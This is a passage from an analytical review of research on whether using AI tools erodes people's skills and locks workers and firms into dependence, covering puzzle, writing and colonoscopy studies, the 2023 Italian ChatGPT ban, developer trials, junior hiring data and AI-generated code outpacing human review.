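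In a smaller experiment, people did have money at stake. Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, paid 124 adults for each logic puzzle they solved. A puzzle consisted of six objects and five clues that together determined their order. Participants worked alone for about 8 minutes, then for 20 minutes with or without AI, then alone again. Each request for help revealed the correct place of one object and cost a fraction of the point that the puzzle was worth:

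| | No AI | AI at 0.18 points a request | AI at 0.10 points a request |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 42 | 39 | 43 |
| Average number of requests | none | 3.3 | 6.7 |
| Gain in correct placements per minute, first test to last | 1.95 | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| Seconds per puzzle in the last test | 92 | 87 | 112 |

The order of the gains matches what the practice effect predicts, but the evidence is weak. Even if AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large between the first and last columns about one time in ten. The people with cheap AI took longer over each puzzle in the last test, and that difference is less likely to be due to chance. All three groups were equally accurate. The effects may be small partly because 33 of the 82 people who could ask for help never did.

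Wu and colleagues put more weight on another result. People who had asked for help went on to make 3.4 correct placements a minute, compared with 3.9 for those who had not. But participants chose whether to ask, and those who found the puzzles hard may have been more likely to do so.

They also found that people's scores with AI overstated what they could do alone. An employer who judges staff only by their work with AI could likewise overestimate their unaided skill, and would discover this only during an outage.

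### When AI help improves later work

While some experiments find a loss of skill after AI assistance, Lira, Rogers and colleagues report in *Coach not crutch* (2025) that people who practised writing with AI wrote better without it afterwards. In one experiment, 2,238 participants took a short lesson on five principles of professional writing, such as making a text easy to read. Some then rewrote a bad cover letter with an AI tool that applied the principles instantly, some rewrote it alone, and some did not practise. Everyone then rewrote another letter without AI.

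The AI group scored 0.38 standard deviations higher than the people who had practised alone, and 0.41 higher on another test the next day. The AI group had spent slightly less time practising and had typed much less. When Lira and colleagues described the experiment to 150 other people, nearly two thirds predicted that practising alone would teach more than practising with AI.

A further experiment, with 2,003 people, suggests why the prediction was wrong. Some participants only looked at a letter that the AI had rewritten, and they improved as much as those who used the tool. The AI seems to have helped by showing people a good example of clear writing, whereas the answer to a fraction problem does not show how to solve it.

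There was also little learning for the AI to displace. On the next day's test, people who had practised alone wrote no better than people who had not practised at all, so a few minutes of rewriting a letter apparently taught them almost nothing. Delegation can only deprive learners of what they would have gained by doing the work themselves, and the puzzle solvers had more to gain, since those who worked without AI nearly doubled their speed.

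In a third experiment, with 2,997 people, practising with AI had a small advantage over feedback from professional editors. However, the main scores came from GPT-4o, which graded each letter on the same five principles the tool applied. Human judges saw smaller differences. Comparing pairs of letters from the first experiment, they preferred the AI group's letters 54% of the time and those of people who had practised alone 50% of the time. They saw no difference between AI practice and the editors' feedback. The paper has not been peer reviewed, but its samples are far larger than those in the programming and puzzle experiments.

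### Help that leaves room for learning

Whether AI help harms learning therefore depends on what work it replaces and what it shows the student. A hint leaves the student to solve the equation, as she will have to in the exam. Frigerio and colleagues cite an experiment on decision-making with a similar result. Participants learned when the AI explained the considerations and left the decision to them. When it recommended a choice, their immediate decisions improved but they learned less.

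The rule "never give the answer" is still too simple. Khan Academy, an educational charity, designed its AI tutor Khanmigo to withhold direct answers. Withholding them makes more sense in mathematics, where the student needs the method more than the result. In the cover-letter experiments, it would have kept people from seeing the finished letter they learned from.

Learners may also get around the restrictions. The broadcaster KQED describes a laboratory study in which researchers told a chatbot not to write for students directly, but the students copied text from it anyway. A guarded tutor that works well in a classroom may fail at home, where students can easily use an unguarded chatbot instead.

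Scores also varied with how people used the AI. In the programming experiment, the seven people who asked it only about concepts averaged 65% on the quiz, while the four who had it write everything averaged 39%. Two people who had it write code and then asked about that code averaged 86%. In the repeated fractions experiment, people who mostly asked for answers solved 65% of the later problems, and those who asked for hints solved 76%.

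These comparisons are weaker evidence than they seem because people chose how to use AI. In the fractions data, for example, the 37 people who said they never used the assistant solved 89% of the final problems, compared with 77% for the group without AI. AI use can hardly explain that difference, since the chat logs show that 31 of the 37 never sent the assistant a message. The 37 were probably more able, more motivated or luckier, even though the groups scored similarly on the easy problems at the start. People who ask for hints may also be better students to begin with.

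The same caution applies to Wu and colleagues' finding about time spent thinking alone. Of two otherwise average participants, the one who spent an extra minute of the twenty working without help was about 1.5% more accurate and 2.5% faster in the last test. How often participants asked for help made no difference once the researchers had adjusted for initial ability. This fits the idea that people should attempt a problem before asking for help. Researchers could test the idea directly by making a random half of participants wait two minutes before the help button worked.

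### Whether people then delegate more

The experiments on programming, fractions, puzzles and cover letters test the practice effect but not the reliance effect, because each ended with a test in which nobody could use AI. To see whether lower skill makes people delegate more, a researcher has to let them choose again whether to use AI.

Liu and colleagues suggest that one session of AI use could lead to another by changing how long people expect tasks to take. After an AI finishes a task in seconds, working unaided may feel slower and harder than before. People then delegate more, which strengthens the expectation of speed. This loop could operate even if a person's ability stayed the same. The higher skip rates are consistent with it, but skipping a problem without penalty is different from choosing to use an AI that costs money or makes mistakes.

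Shen and Tamkin saw something closer to growing reliance. Four of their programmers began by asking the AI a question or two and ended by letting it write all the code. They may have delegated more because they had learned too little from the first feature to build the second, because they were short of time, or because they had discovered how good the assistant was. Four people are too few to tell which.

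In the puzzle experiment, people asked for help about twice as often when they lost 0.10 points for it as when they lost 0.18, although chance could explain the difference. This is some evidence that people delegate less when they lose more points for it. Wu and colleagues did not vary skill, so the experiment provides no evidence about its effect. The cover-letter experiment provides a hint in the other direction, because after one short session, people who had practised with AI rated their own writing about as highly as the others did and were no more likely to ask for extra feedback.

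A direct test of whether lost skill increases later reliance on AI would need at least three groups. Suppose one group uses AI for a month while another works by hand, and afterward the first delegates 60% of its tasks and the second 45%. Lower skill could explain the 15-point difference, but so could habit or greater trust in the tool. A third group would use AI for a month and then train until its members were as skilled as the people who had worked by hand. If this group delegated 55% of its tasks, lost skill would account for about 5 of the 15 points, and habit and trust for the rest.

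Researchers would have to repeat this for different kinds of work, because the effect may change direction. In Caosun and Aral's model, experts delegate more than novices when their skill makes the AI's output much better, so training people in such work would increase delegation. The models of lock-in through individual skill all depend on how strongly people respond to losing skill, which these experiments don't estimate.

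### Learners, experts and lasting loss

These studies mainly detect slower learning, because most participants were learning something new. The programmers did not know Trio beforehand, so they had no skill in it to lose. In the puzzle experiment, even the group with cheap AI got faster between the first test and the last. Slower learning would matter for a trainee at Ruth's firm, but these results do not show that Ruth would lose a skill she had used for years.

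Skill loss and slow learning may also differ in how easily people can reverse them. A student who misses twenty minutes of practice might catch up with twenty minutes of practice later. If so, the AI delayed her learning without making it harder for her to work unaided in future. None of these experiments tested this by giving the AI group extra practice afterwards.

Evidence on experienced workers has to come from other studies, and much of it is not experimental. The best-known study compared the results of doctors who perform colonoscopies before and after AI was introduced, without random assignment.

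Another limitation is that the experiments were short. The fractions sessions lasted about 15 minutes, and Liu and colleagues tested people immediately afterwards. Only the cover-letter experiments included a test the next day. Liu and colleagues cite a trial by Barcaui (2025), which found lasting declines in undergraduates' results after AI-assisted coursework. Frigerio and colleagues point out that brief experiments do not establish whether early effects become a lasting loss of skill.

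The worked example of Huang and Vishnoi's model shows how a short study can mislead. At time 2, its two trainees, Ana (0.57) and Ben (0.43), have both improved, but they are behind a trainee who has never used AI, who would be at about 0.63. A researcher who stopped then would report that AI slows learning, but would miss that Ana is about to take her work back from the AI and that Ben will end up with no skill.

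Companies that run AI systems could follow people for much longer than experiments do. But *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that usage data, while covering far more people than experiments, don't show what those people learn, as experiments do. For example, a record that an accountant delegated 400 reconciliations doesn't show whether she could still do one herself.

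### Testing people at random moments

Huang and Vishnoi propose to fill this gap with probe tasks. People use AI as they like in their ordinary work, but occasionally they must do a randomly chosen task without it. Their performance on these tasks measures unaided skill, and the share of other tasks they hand to AI measures delegation.

The choice of tasks has to be random because people do not delegate at random. Suppose half a trainee's accounts are easy and half are hard, and that working alone she has an average error score of 0.04 on the easy ones and 0.36 on the hard ones. Her overall error score would be 0.20, which is a skill of 0.55 on Huang and Vishnoi's scale (1 minus the square root of the error). If she delegated the hard accounts and did only the easy ones herself, her error score would be 0.04 and her apparent skill 0.80. Her manager would think she was improving, although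 she had only stopped doing the hard accounts.

With repeated measurements, a researcher could estimate how fast people forget and how fast they adjust their delegation. Huang and Vishnoi illustrate the method with an invented person who handles 50 tasks in each of four periods. The AI's skill is 0.80, while hers falls from 0.70 to 0.60 as her delegation rises from 20% to 38%. From these figures they estimate that forgetting is 2.4 times as fast as learning. They calculate that someone with her initial skill would have had to delegate less than about 10% of her work to avoid eventually delegating all of it.

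Three results would count against their model:

- People's starting skill and delegation do not predict their later unaided skill.
- Among people with the same starting skill, those who delegate more at first do just as well later.
- A better AI does not lower the amount of early delegation that leads to dependence.

Probe tasks give participants some practice, which could weaken the effect the researcher wants to measure. This distortion would be small in Huang and Vishnoi's model. If forgetting is twice as fast as learning, someone who does only one task in ten by hand still falls to a skill level of about 0.05. Real people might benefit more from occasional practice, so researchers should give some participants fewer probes than others to check for this.

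A few probes also give only a rough estimate of one person's accuracy. If a trainee gets 60% of accounts right, her score on 20 probes could easily fall between 40% and 80%. Averages over a hundred trainees would be much more precise, but the model predicts that individuals on either side of a boundary will move apart, and an average can hide this.

### An experiment on the whole loop

Probe tasks alone would show how skill and delegation change, but not which causes the other. To find out, a researcher would also have to vary each of them at random. One possible design would follow 900 trainee accountants for two and a half years, in three groups of 300. The first group would get the software immediately, the second after six months and the third after eighteen. All the trainees would do regular probe tasks and lose a small part of their bonus for each account they delegated, much as participants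 in the puzzle experiment lost points for each request.

| Months | What changes | What it tests | Result in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | Only the first group has the software | Practice effect | The first group does worse on probe tasks |
| 7–12 | The second group gets it on the same terms | Path dependence | The first group still delegates more, and the gap is not closing |
| 13–18 | A random half of the first two groups gets refresher training | Reliance effect | The people with training delegate less than those without it |
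| 19–30 | The third group gets the software, and its price rises for everyone until a practised person would do better by hand | Lock-in | First-group trainees without the refresher keep paying for the software, while the third group works by hand |

The final stage lasts a year to give people time to relearn the job. The researchers would also have to use the same version of the AI throughout, because an improvement in month 15 would increase delegation regardless of any change in people's skill.

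A second sample of experienced accountants would show whether the software erodes skills they already have. This group would probably need a longer first stage, because a well-practised skill may take more than six months to fade.

Even this experiment would leave out the institutional effect. If only some people in an office had the software, their employer could not move its deadlines or stop hiring clerks on the assumption that everyone used it. To measure such changes, the researchers would have to assign whole offices at random, and 900 trainees in offices of ten would make only 90 offices to compare. Few firms would agree to have the way they close their books assigned at random for two and a half years.

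## What happens when the tool is taken away

Researchers can rarely make an office give up its software, but sometimes a manager replaces it or a regulator bans it. These withdrawals are the most direct test of lock-in because researchers can see how well people work without the tool and whether they go back to it.

Output can drop on the first day without a tool even if nobody has lost skill, so the useful comparison is with people's work before they had the tool. Suppose Ruth could reconcile 10 accounts a day before she had accounting software and 15 with it. If she falls to 10 when the software is taken away, she has lost only its help. If she falls to 7 but is back at 10 within a fortnight, she was only out of practice. If she is still at 7 after a year of doing the work by hand, her loss of skill is lasting.

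### An accounting firm gives up its software

A company much like Ruth's went through this in 2015. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes AccComp, its name for an accounting firm in northern Europe with nearly 1,000 employees. Some of the firm's accountants kept records of clients' fixed assets, such as buildings and machinery, which lose value each year. A client may report one loss of value in its accounts and a different one to the tax office. If a machine loses €10,000 in the accounts and €25,000 for tax, somebody has to record the €15,000 difference and track it in later years.

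From 2008 a specialised program did this work. The accountants entered each asset's price and the method for writing it down, and the program produced a report laid out like the tax form. In 2015 the managers wanted to run everything on one platform, so they replaced the program with a company-wide system that had no such function. They did not realise how much the accountants had come to rely on the old program.

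The accountants went back to spreadsheets. Some months later, clients and the tax agency began asking about balance sheets that did not match. Nobody had recorded the differences between the accounts and the tax figures. The old program had always done this, and one accountant said she and her colleagues had not known it was necessary. The colleague responsible for keeping everyone's knowledge up to date had left soon after the managers' decision. AccComp had to call in consultants from the old program's vendor to trace the errors.

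Not knowing that a step exists is worse than the slowness that Ruth's firm had to plan for. A slow accountant can ask for more time, but if she doesn't know she has missed a step, she will see no reason to delay and will send out the wrong figures.

To recover, the accountants read the tax rules and studied old client files to work out how the program had calculated its results. Managers made training compulsory and had the accountants write manuals. By mid-2017, about two years after the change, their skills were clearly improving. If Ruth's colleagues also needed two years to relearn their work, at the same extra cost per month, her firm would keep its software until the price passed £13,000 a month instead of £11,500.

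Rinta-Kahila and colleagues attribute the loss of skill to two loops of complacency, one among the accountants and one at the company. The program was almost never wrong, so the accountants stopped checking its reports and following changes in the law. As they understood less, the task became harder to do without the program, which gave them more reason to rely on it. The company saw faster work and no mistakes, so it had no obvious reason to insist on training. It encouraged most of the accountants to attend outside courses but did not require them to, and it never tested their skills. The accountants seldom looked at the program's explanations of its calculations, but knowing that the explanations were there made it easier to trust the results.

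The evidence for these loops comes from 25 interviews with 16 people. The interviews began in November 2016, after the program was gone, so the researchers relied on people's memories and had no test scores from earlier years. Two of the accountants joined the department at about the time the program arrived and probably never learned the difficult cases, so they would be examples of slower learning rather than lost skill.

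The accountants pleaded with their managers to build the missing functions into the new system. This is consistent with the reliance effect, but skilled accountants would also have wanted a program that saved them so much time. AccComp's managers dropped the program without knowing how hard it would be to work without it. If they had known, they might have kept it, and the company would have been locked in without anyone outside noticing.

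### Colonoscopies with and without AI

Hospitals have a better record of skill for doctors who perform colonoscopies. They track each doctor's adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. Software can now analyze the camera's video and draw a box around anything that looks like an adenoma.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, compared colonoscopies performed without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before the centres introduced AI and the three months after. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the 19 doctors, all experienced, found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the earlier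 rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the later patients.

The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for differences such as patients' age and sex. Romańczyk was surprised by it and speculated that over-reliance on AI was partly responsible (Rogelberg, Fortune, 2025). But the study compared two periods, so anything else that changed between them could have contributed. The review lists seasonal variation, longer-term trends and a different mix of patients. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned against concluding that AI alone had reduced the doctors' skill (Science Media Centre Spain, *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills*, 2025).

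The Hospitalist reports that once the centres had AI, they chose at random which examinations would use it. This stopped doctors from saving the easy patients for unassisted work, but it did not make later patients comparable with earlier ones. The decline was steeper at centres that had started with higher detection rates. The researchers took this as a sign that even highly skilled doctors are vulnerable, but chance could produce the same pattern, because a centre with an unusually good three months will tend to do worse in the next three.

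The Polish doctors had not lost their AI, either. They were still using it in other examinations during the same weeks. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, tested a real withdrawal. Thirteen doctors at three Norwegian clinics performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

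| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had AI. Once they lost it, they did about as well as at the start, after adjustment for differences between patients. The experienced doctors' results hardly changed at any stage. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish decline may fade once doctors stop using AI. They cite an experiment in which people's eyes moved less across the screen when AI was marking polyps. A doctor with that habit could drop it quickly and still know what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues' conclusion, quoted by HMP Global Learning Network, refers to an effect on doctors' "behaviour", a term that covers a lapse in attention as well as a loss of skill.

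The Norwegian result does not rule out a loss. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error runs from about 23%, which would be a fall, to about 31%, which would be a rise, and the lower end is close to what happened in Poland. These doctors got no benefit from the AI, so they may have ignored it and delegated nothing. The less experienced doctors were still learning during the years-long study, and their progress could have hidden some loss of skill. Three of them performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last stage.

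The timing of the examinations also makes a short lapse hard to detect. The experienced doctors' examinations in the last stage took place, on average, about four months after their examinations with AI. If their detection rate had dropped for three weeks and then recovered, the average for the whole stage would barely show it. Week-by-week results after the AI was withdrawn would show whether there was a short lapse.

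Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which doctors' unassisted detection rates held steady after AI was introduced. That study has the same weakness as Pedersen and colleagues' own, since doctors may improve over three years for other reasons. Together, the colonoscopy studies make a temporary fall in unassisted detection plausible but don't show a lasting one.

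### Four weeks without ChatGPT

On 1 April 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns, then lifted the ban about four weeks later. Programmers in nearby countries kept their access, so economists could compare the two groups' activity on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Kreitmeir and Raschky published a first estimate within three weeks of the ban, in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), and later replaced it with a larger study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024). *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) covers a longer period.

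| | First estimate (2023) | Replacement (2024) | Bonabi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmers | over 8,000 | over 36,000 | 88,022 |
| Countries compared with Italy | Austria, France | Austria, France, Spain | France, Portugal |
| Time covered after the ban began | about a week | four working days | eight weeks |
| Main result | Output down by about 50% for two days | No overall change in output | Productivity down by 6.4% |

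The 50% figure refers only to releases, which are finished versions of a program that users can download. On a given day, 2.4% of the programmers who named an employer or other organisation published a release, and the ban lowered this by 1.2 percentage points for two working days. The broader measures of output showed no clear change.

In the larger study, less experienced programmers did better without ChatGPT. In the first two working days without it, they were about 10% more likely to produce something, and project owners accepted more of their changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that beginners had been losing time to wrong answers they could not recognise. They cite a test in which ChatGPT got 52% of 517 programming questions wrong. That explanation fits the chatbot of early 2023 better than later models.

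Bonabi and colleagues found the reverse. The ban reduced novices' productivity the most. The study's length may explain some of the disagreement, because the beginners' gain was already shrinking by the third day. The measures also differ. Bonabi and colleagues counted new projects and changes to code, so a programmer who wrote less but made fewer mistakes would appear less productive.

They also found that programmers took up 8.4% fewer new programming languages during the ban. This doesn't necessarily mean that programmers learned more when they had ChatGPT, which would contradict the practice effect. A programmer who has ChatGPT write a script in an unfamiliar language counts as having taken it up, even if she could not write any of it herself.

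None of these figures measures lost skill, because ChatGPT had been available for only four months and the studies compare programmers' work during the ban with their work when they had ChatGPT. The 6.4% fall is closer to what the tool had been adding, like Ruth's drop from 15 accounts to 10. It is approximate because programmers in Italy could still use GitHub Copilot, an AI tool for completing code.

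Italians tried to get ChatGPT back. Within days, they searched more for virtual private networks, which can make a user appear to be in another country, and made more use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location. In the first version of their paper, Kreitmeir and Raschky suspected that the time programmers spent on such workarounds had caused the brief dip in releases. The workarounds show that people wanted the tool, but people had also wanted it in November 2022, before they could have become dependent on it.

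### Outages and short breaks

Technical failures also take AI away without warning. In November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, a company that carries much of the internet's traffic, disrupted ChatGPT and many other services. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026) describes a planned outage, in which office workers and other professionals went without such chatbots for four days, kept diaries, and were then interviewed. Diaries can reveal unthinking uses of AI that people might not mention in a survey, but they are less useful for measuring how much worse the work was.

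Taking a tool away briefly can make people look more dependent on it than they are. Someone who expects her chatbot back on Friday may put off a difficult report until then. Her output drops sharply, although she could have written the report without it. She also has little reason to relearn anything, whereas AccComp's accountants had to relearn their work because their program was gone for good.

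A short interruption can also make people look less dependent than they are. AccComp's errors were discovered only after some months, so a four-day test of its accountants might have found nothing wrong. Ruth's firm could get through a one-day software failure in the middle of the month and still be unable to close the books without the software.

In September 2026, OpenAI paused tool use by its most capable models after safety incidents. If the company recorded how its engineers worked during the pause, the records could help show how much the engineers depend on such models. But if engineers switched to an older model, their work would reflect how good that model was rather than what they could do alone.

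### Unwilling or unable

People may refuse to work without a tool even if they are able to. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, saw this in a trial with programmers. In its first trial, in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer to finish a task when they could use AI. For the second, which began that August, METR recruited 57 programmers to work on their own projects. The programmers listed their tasks in advance, and METR randomly assigned whether they could use AI for each one.

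According to METR (2026), more programmers than before turned the trial down because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the trial for the same reason. One programmer completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

This biased the results, because the missing tasks were mostly ones where people expected AI to help the most. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand, and AI halves the time for four of them but makes no difference to the rest. AI then saves 20 hours out of 100, or 20%. If she withholds three of the four tasks that AI speeds up, the saving across the seven tasks left in the trial is 5 hours out of 70, or about 7%.

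In METR's raw data, AI cut the time per task by 18% for the ten programmers who had also been in the first trial and by 4% for the new recruits. Both estimates are too imprecise to rule out no effect. METR believes the real savings were probably larger, but calls its data very weak evidence of their size. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a saving of about 20% after allowing for the missing tasks and people. Its author chose assumptions that favoured a high figure, to see how much the gaps could matter.

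The programmers' comments suggest that they could work without AI but didn't want to. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take him 20 by hand, so he could evidently still do them. Another compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. METR thinks programmers refused mainly because they expected AI to save them more time than before. It had also cut their pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made slow work less attractive.

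Lost skill could still have played a part, since the reliance effect would make slower programmers more likely to refuse. Slowing down would also make the AI look better than it is. If a task takes nine hours with AI, the saving is 10% for someone who needs ten hours without it, but 18% for someone who has slowed to eleven. So when a later trial finds a larger saving than an earlier one, the tools may have improved, the programmers may have got worse at working without AI, or both.

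Higher pay would help distinguish unwillingness to work without AI from lost skill. For a high enough fee, an unwilling programmer will work without AI as well as she ever did, while one who has lost skill may accept the fee but will work more slowly or less well than she did before she had AI. METR is considering shorter, more intensive trials, possibly with higher pay, to reduce refusals. To test for lost skill too, it would have to give the same people similar tasks without AI year after year.

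### Restoring a skill while keeping the tool

An organisation can also restore a skill before it loses the tool. By the mid-2000s, the US Naval Academy had stopped teaching its future officers to find a ship's position from the stars, because satellite navigation was easier and far more accurate. It began teaching the method again in 2015, partly out of concern that an enemy could jam or attack the satellite system. The US Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped teaching it, so the knowledge had survived elsewhere, as knowledge of insect ecology had in Texas.

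The Navy still uses satellite navigation, but its officers learn the older method as a backup, so they can delegate nearly all of their navigation and still keep some skill. In Huang and Vishnoi's model, people practise only when they choose to work without the AI. An employer that schedules practice can make people practise even when they would have chosen to use the AI, though this takes time. But a course at the academy may not be enough. Officers who measure the height of a star as students and never again at sea will probably forget how to do it, as the airline pilots had forgotten how to navigate by radio beacon.

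AccComp tried a similar compromise once its accountants had begun to recover. It automated some of the more repetitive work again, but managers now expected each team to understand the tax rules itself and to ask its leader only when nobody else knew the answer.

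## Evidence from workplaces and education since generative AI

Firms and schools have had about four years to adapt to generative AI, since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, whereas AccComp had seven years to rearrange its work around one program. Four years is long enough to hire fewer trainees, change how staff check work or rewrite a course, and any of these changes could make an organisation need AI more later.

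Most of the data so far show only adoption, meaning that people use AI. Ruth's firm adopted its software on the first day, became dependent on it as the staff lost their speed, and was eventually locked in, but a count of users would have been the same at every stage.

### Fewer young workers in exposed jobs

Junior hiring matters because people who never start a job can't later do it without AI or teach it to others. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) tracked junior hiring through the records of ADP, a payroll company for American employers. Their sample covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month at the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how far language models could take over their tasks, then compared workers of the same age across the groups.

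Between November 2022 and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and rose by 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the other jobs. A year earlier, the shortfall was 15%. Older workers showed no comparable gap, and the shortfall came mostly from firms hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more.

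Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused these facts. Education may explain part of the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, because exposed jobs tend to employ graduates. When the researchers compared occupations with similar shares of graduates, the gap fell from 18 percentage points to 9. The smaller figure is the better estimate if something else has hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, but the larger one is better if a high share of graduates simply reflects work that AI can do.

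The payroll sample may also overstate the national gap. Between 2022 and 2024 the gap was 13 points in the ADP data but only 2 in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and the 2-point gap could be due to chance. The two sources show similar gaps in professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points. They differ most in education, health and public administration. So the evidence of a decline is fairly good for offices like Ruth's but weak for the economy as a whole.

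### Remote work as a rival explanation

Desk jobs are the most exposed to AI, and people can do most of them from home. Remote work could make employers less willing to hire beginners, who learn less without experienced colleagues nearby. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) tried to separate the effects of AI and remote work using 243 million hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. Exposure to AI, considered alone, was associated with a fall in junior hiring. When they considered both factors together, remote work still predicted the fall, but the estimate for AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

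The timing supports them. The economist David Deming points out in *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* (2026) that the decline in junior hiring began in early 2022, several months before ChatGPT's release.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could on the payroll data, and AI exposure still predicted a falling share of juniors among new hires. Adjusting for remote work reduced the gap in their own analysis only from 18 points to 15. The two teams measured different things, one using workers' ages and the other using ratings of each role's seniority drawn from online profiles. They also disagree less than it seems about the period before ChatGPT. In the payroll data, exposed jobs grew rapidly during the pandemic, then fell back to about their earlier position by November 2022. The decline continued for more than three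 years after that, which the end of the boom alone would not explain.

Deming suggests that both explanations could be right. Remote work turned routine junior tasks into files and written instructions that a machine can read, which made the tasks easier to hand to AI.

The remedy depends on whether remote work or AI explains the decline in early-career hiring. The University of Warwick's announcement of the study, *New research shows that remote work, not AI, is linked to declining early-career hiring*, suggests that employers could redesign hybrid work around training and mentoring. If AI now does the work juniors used to learn from, bringing everyone back to the office wouldn't restore that work.

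### Why graduate unemployment has not jumped

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no spike in graduate unemployment in the summer of 2026, which a collapse in junior hiring might be expected to cause. Using the monthly government survey that measures American unemployment, they also found no significant rise relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. Unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 was 7.3% from June to August, according to the Greek news site Reporter.gr, compared with summer averages of 6.3% to 7.8% since 2022, according to TechRadar's *New data suggests recent grads aren't being hit by AI effect*. Including graduates who wanted a job but were not looking for one raised the rate by nearly two points, but this broader rate did not increase significantly in 2026 either.

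This result is compatible with the payroll data. A graduate who can't find an accounting job and manages a shop instead doesn't raise the unemployment rate, but the accounting profession has lost a trainee. In the ADP sample, growth in less exposed jobs offset most of the fall in exposed ones, and total employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by only about 2%. Fairlie and Wu's finding is good evidence against mass unemployment among graduates, but it provides much less evidence about who is learning which trade.

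Firms that use AI heavily may be hiring more people. NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) describes a study of more than 21,000 American firms by the finance company Ramp and the research firm Revelio Labs. At the firms that spent most on AI, entry-level staff grew by 12% in the two years after adoption. But fast-growing firms can afford both more software and more staff, so this doesn't show that AI led to the hiring.

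Rost and Stephany (2026), in *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, surveyed managers at 1,435 German firms. The managers, most of them probably chief executives or board members, expected on average that AI would reduce their hiring over the next two years, of beginners more than of experienced staff. Their answers contradicted Rost and Stephany's prediction that firms would want more experienced people to supervise the AI.

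The survey also included an experiment. All the managers imagined a lasting need for extra capacity, but a random half read that the tasks were standardised, while the rest read that the tasks required judgment and knowledge of the context. The second group was less willing to use AI instead of hiring a beginner, by 0.54 points on a five-point scale. Managers may act differently when they have a real vacancy to fill. But if they act as they answered, AI will first take over routine work, which is where beginners have usually started.

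Even if AI caused the whole gap, the supply of experienced people would have shrunk only slightly so far. Suppose a profession takes on 1,000 people a year and each stays for 30 years. If its four youngest year groups are 19% too small, it is missing 760 of 30,000 people, or 2.5%. Hiring would have to stay low for decades before the whole profession was 19% smaller, and until then firms could make up much of the shortage by recruiting again. The junior hiring data are consistent with the start of an institutional effect, but they don't show that any employer now depends on AI.

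### When AI writes more code than people can check

Software companies provide clearer evidence that one use of AI can create demand for another. Programmers submit changes to a program as pull requests, which a colleague normally reviews before the changes go in. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized company told its engineers to use AI to double within a year the number of pull requests they completed. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's records for 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

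Output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3, or 2.09 times the earlier level. AI wrote about 90% of them by the end. The total number of pull requests more than tripled, partly because more people were submitting them, but the number of reviewers grew by only half. Suppose there were 100 pull requests at the start. In proportion, the company's figures then look roughly like this:

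| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed it | 89 | 211 |
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |
| An AI reviewed it | 19 | 260 |

People reviewed more than twice as many changes as before but still fell behind. The company used AI reviewers to make up the shortfall, and late in the period it began approving some changes automatically.

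AI authors and AI reviewers are complements, like the two investments in Redding's trap. If the company kept its AI authors but stopped using AI review, its staff would have to review about 31% more changes to bring human coverage back to 89%. To comment on the same share of changes as before, they would have to comment on nearly twice as many. Restoring human checking would be much easier if the company also went back to writing code by hand.

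The records directly show this institutional effect, but it is less clear whether it amounts to dependence. If the company stopped using AI both to write and to review code, the number of changes might fall back to what its human reviewers can handle. But somebody would still have to maintain the existing code, which grew from about 4 million lines to 6.5 million between 2024 and 2026. He and colleagues did not test whether the developers could do so without AI.

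Reviewing code is also a form of practice. A programmer who reads a colleague's change learns how that part of the system works, and a comment can teach the colleague something too. Now that a smaller share of changes gets a written comment, developers across a company may lose some of this practice and come to know less about their own product. This is a guess until somebody measures what they know.

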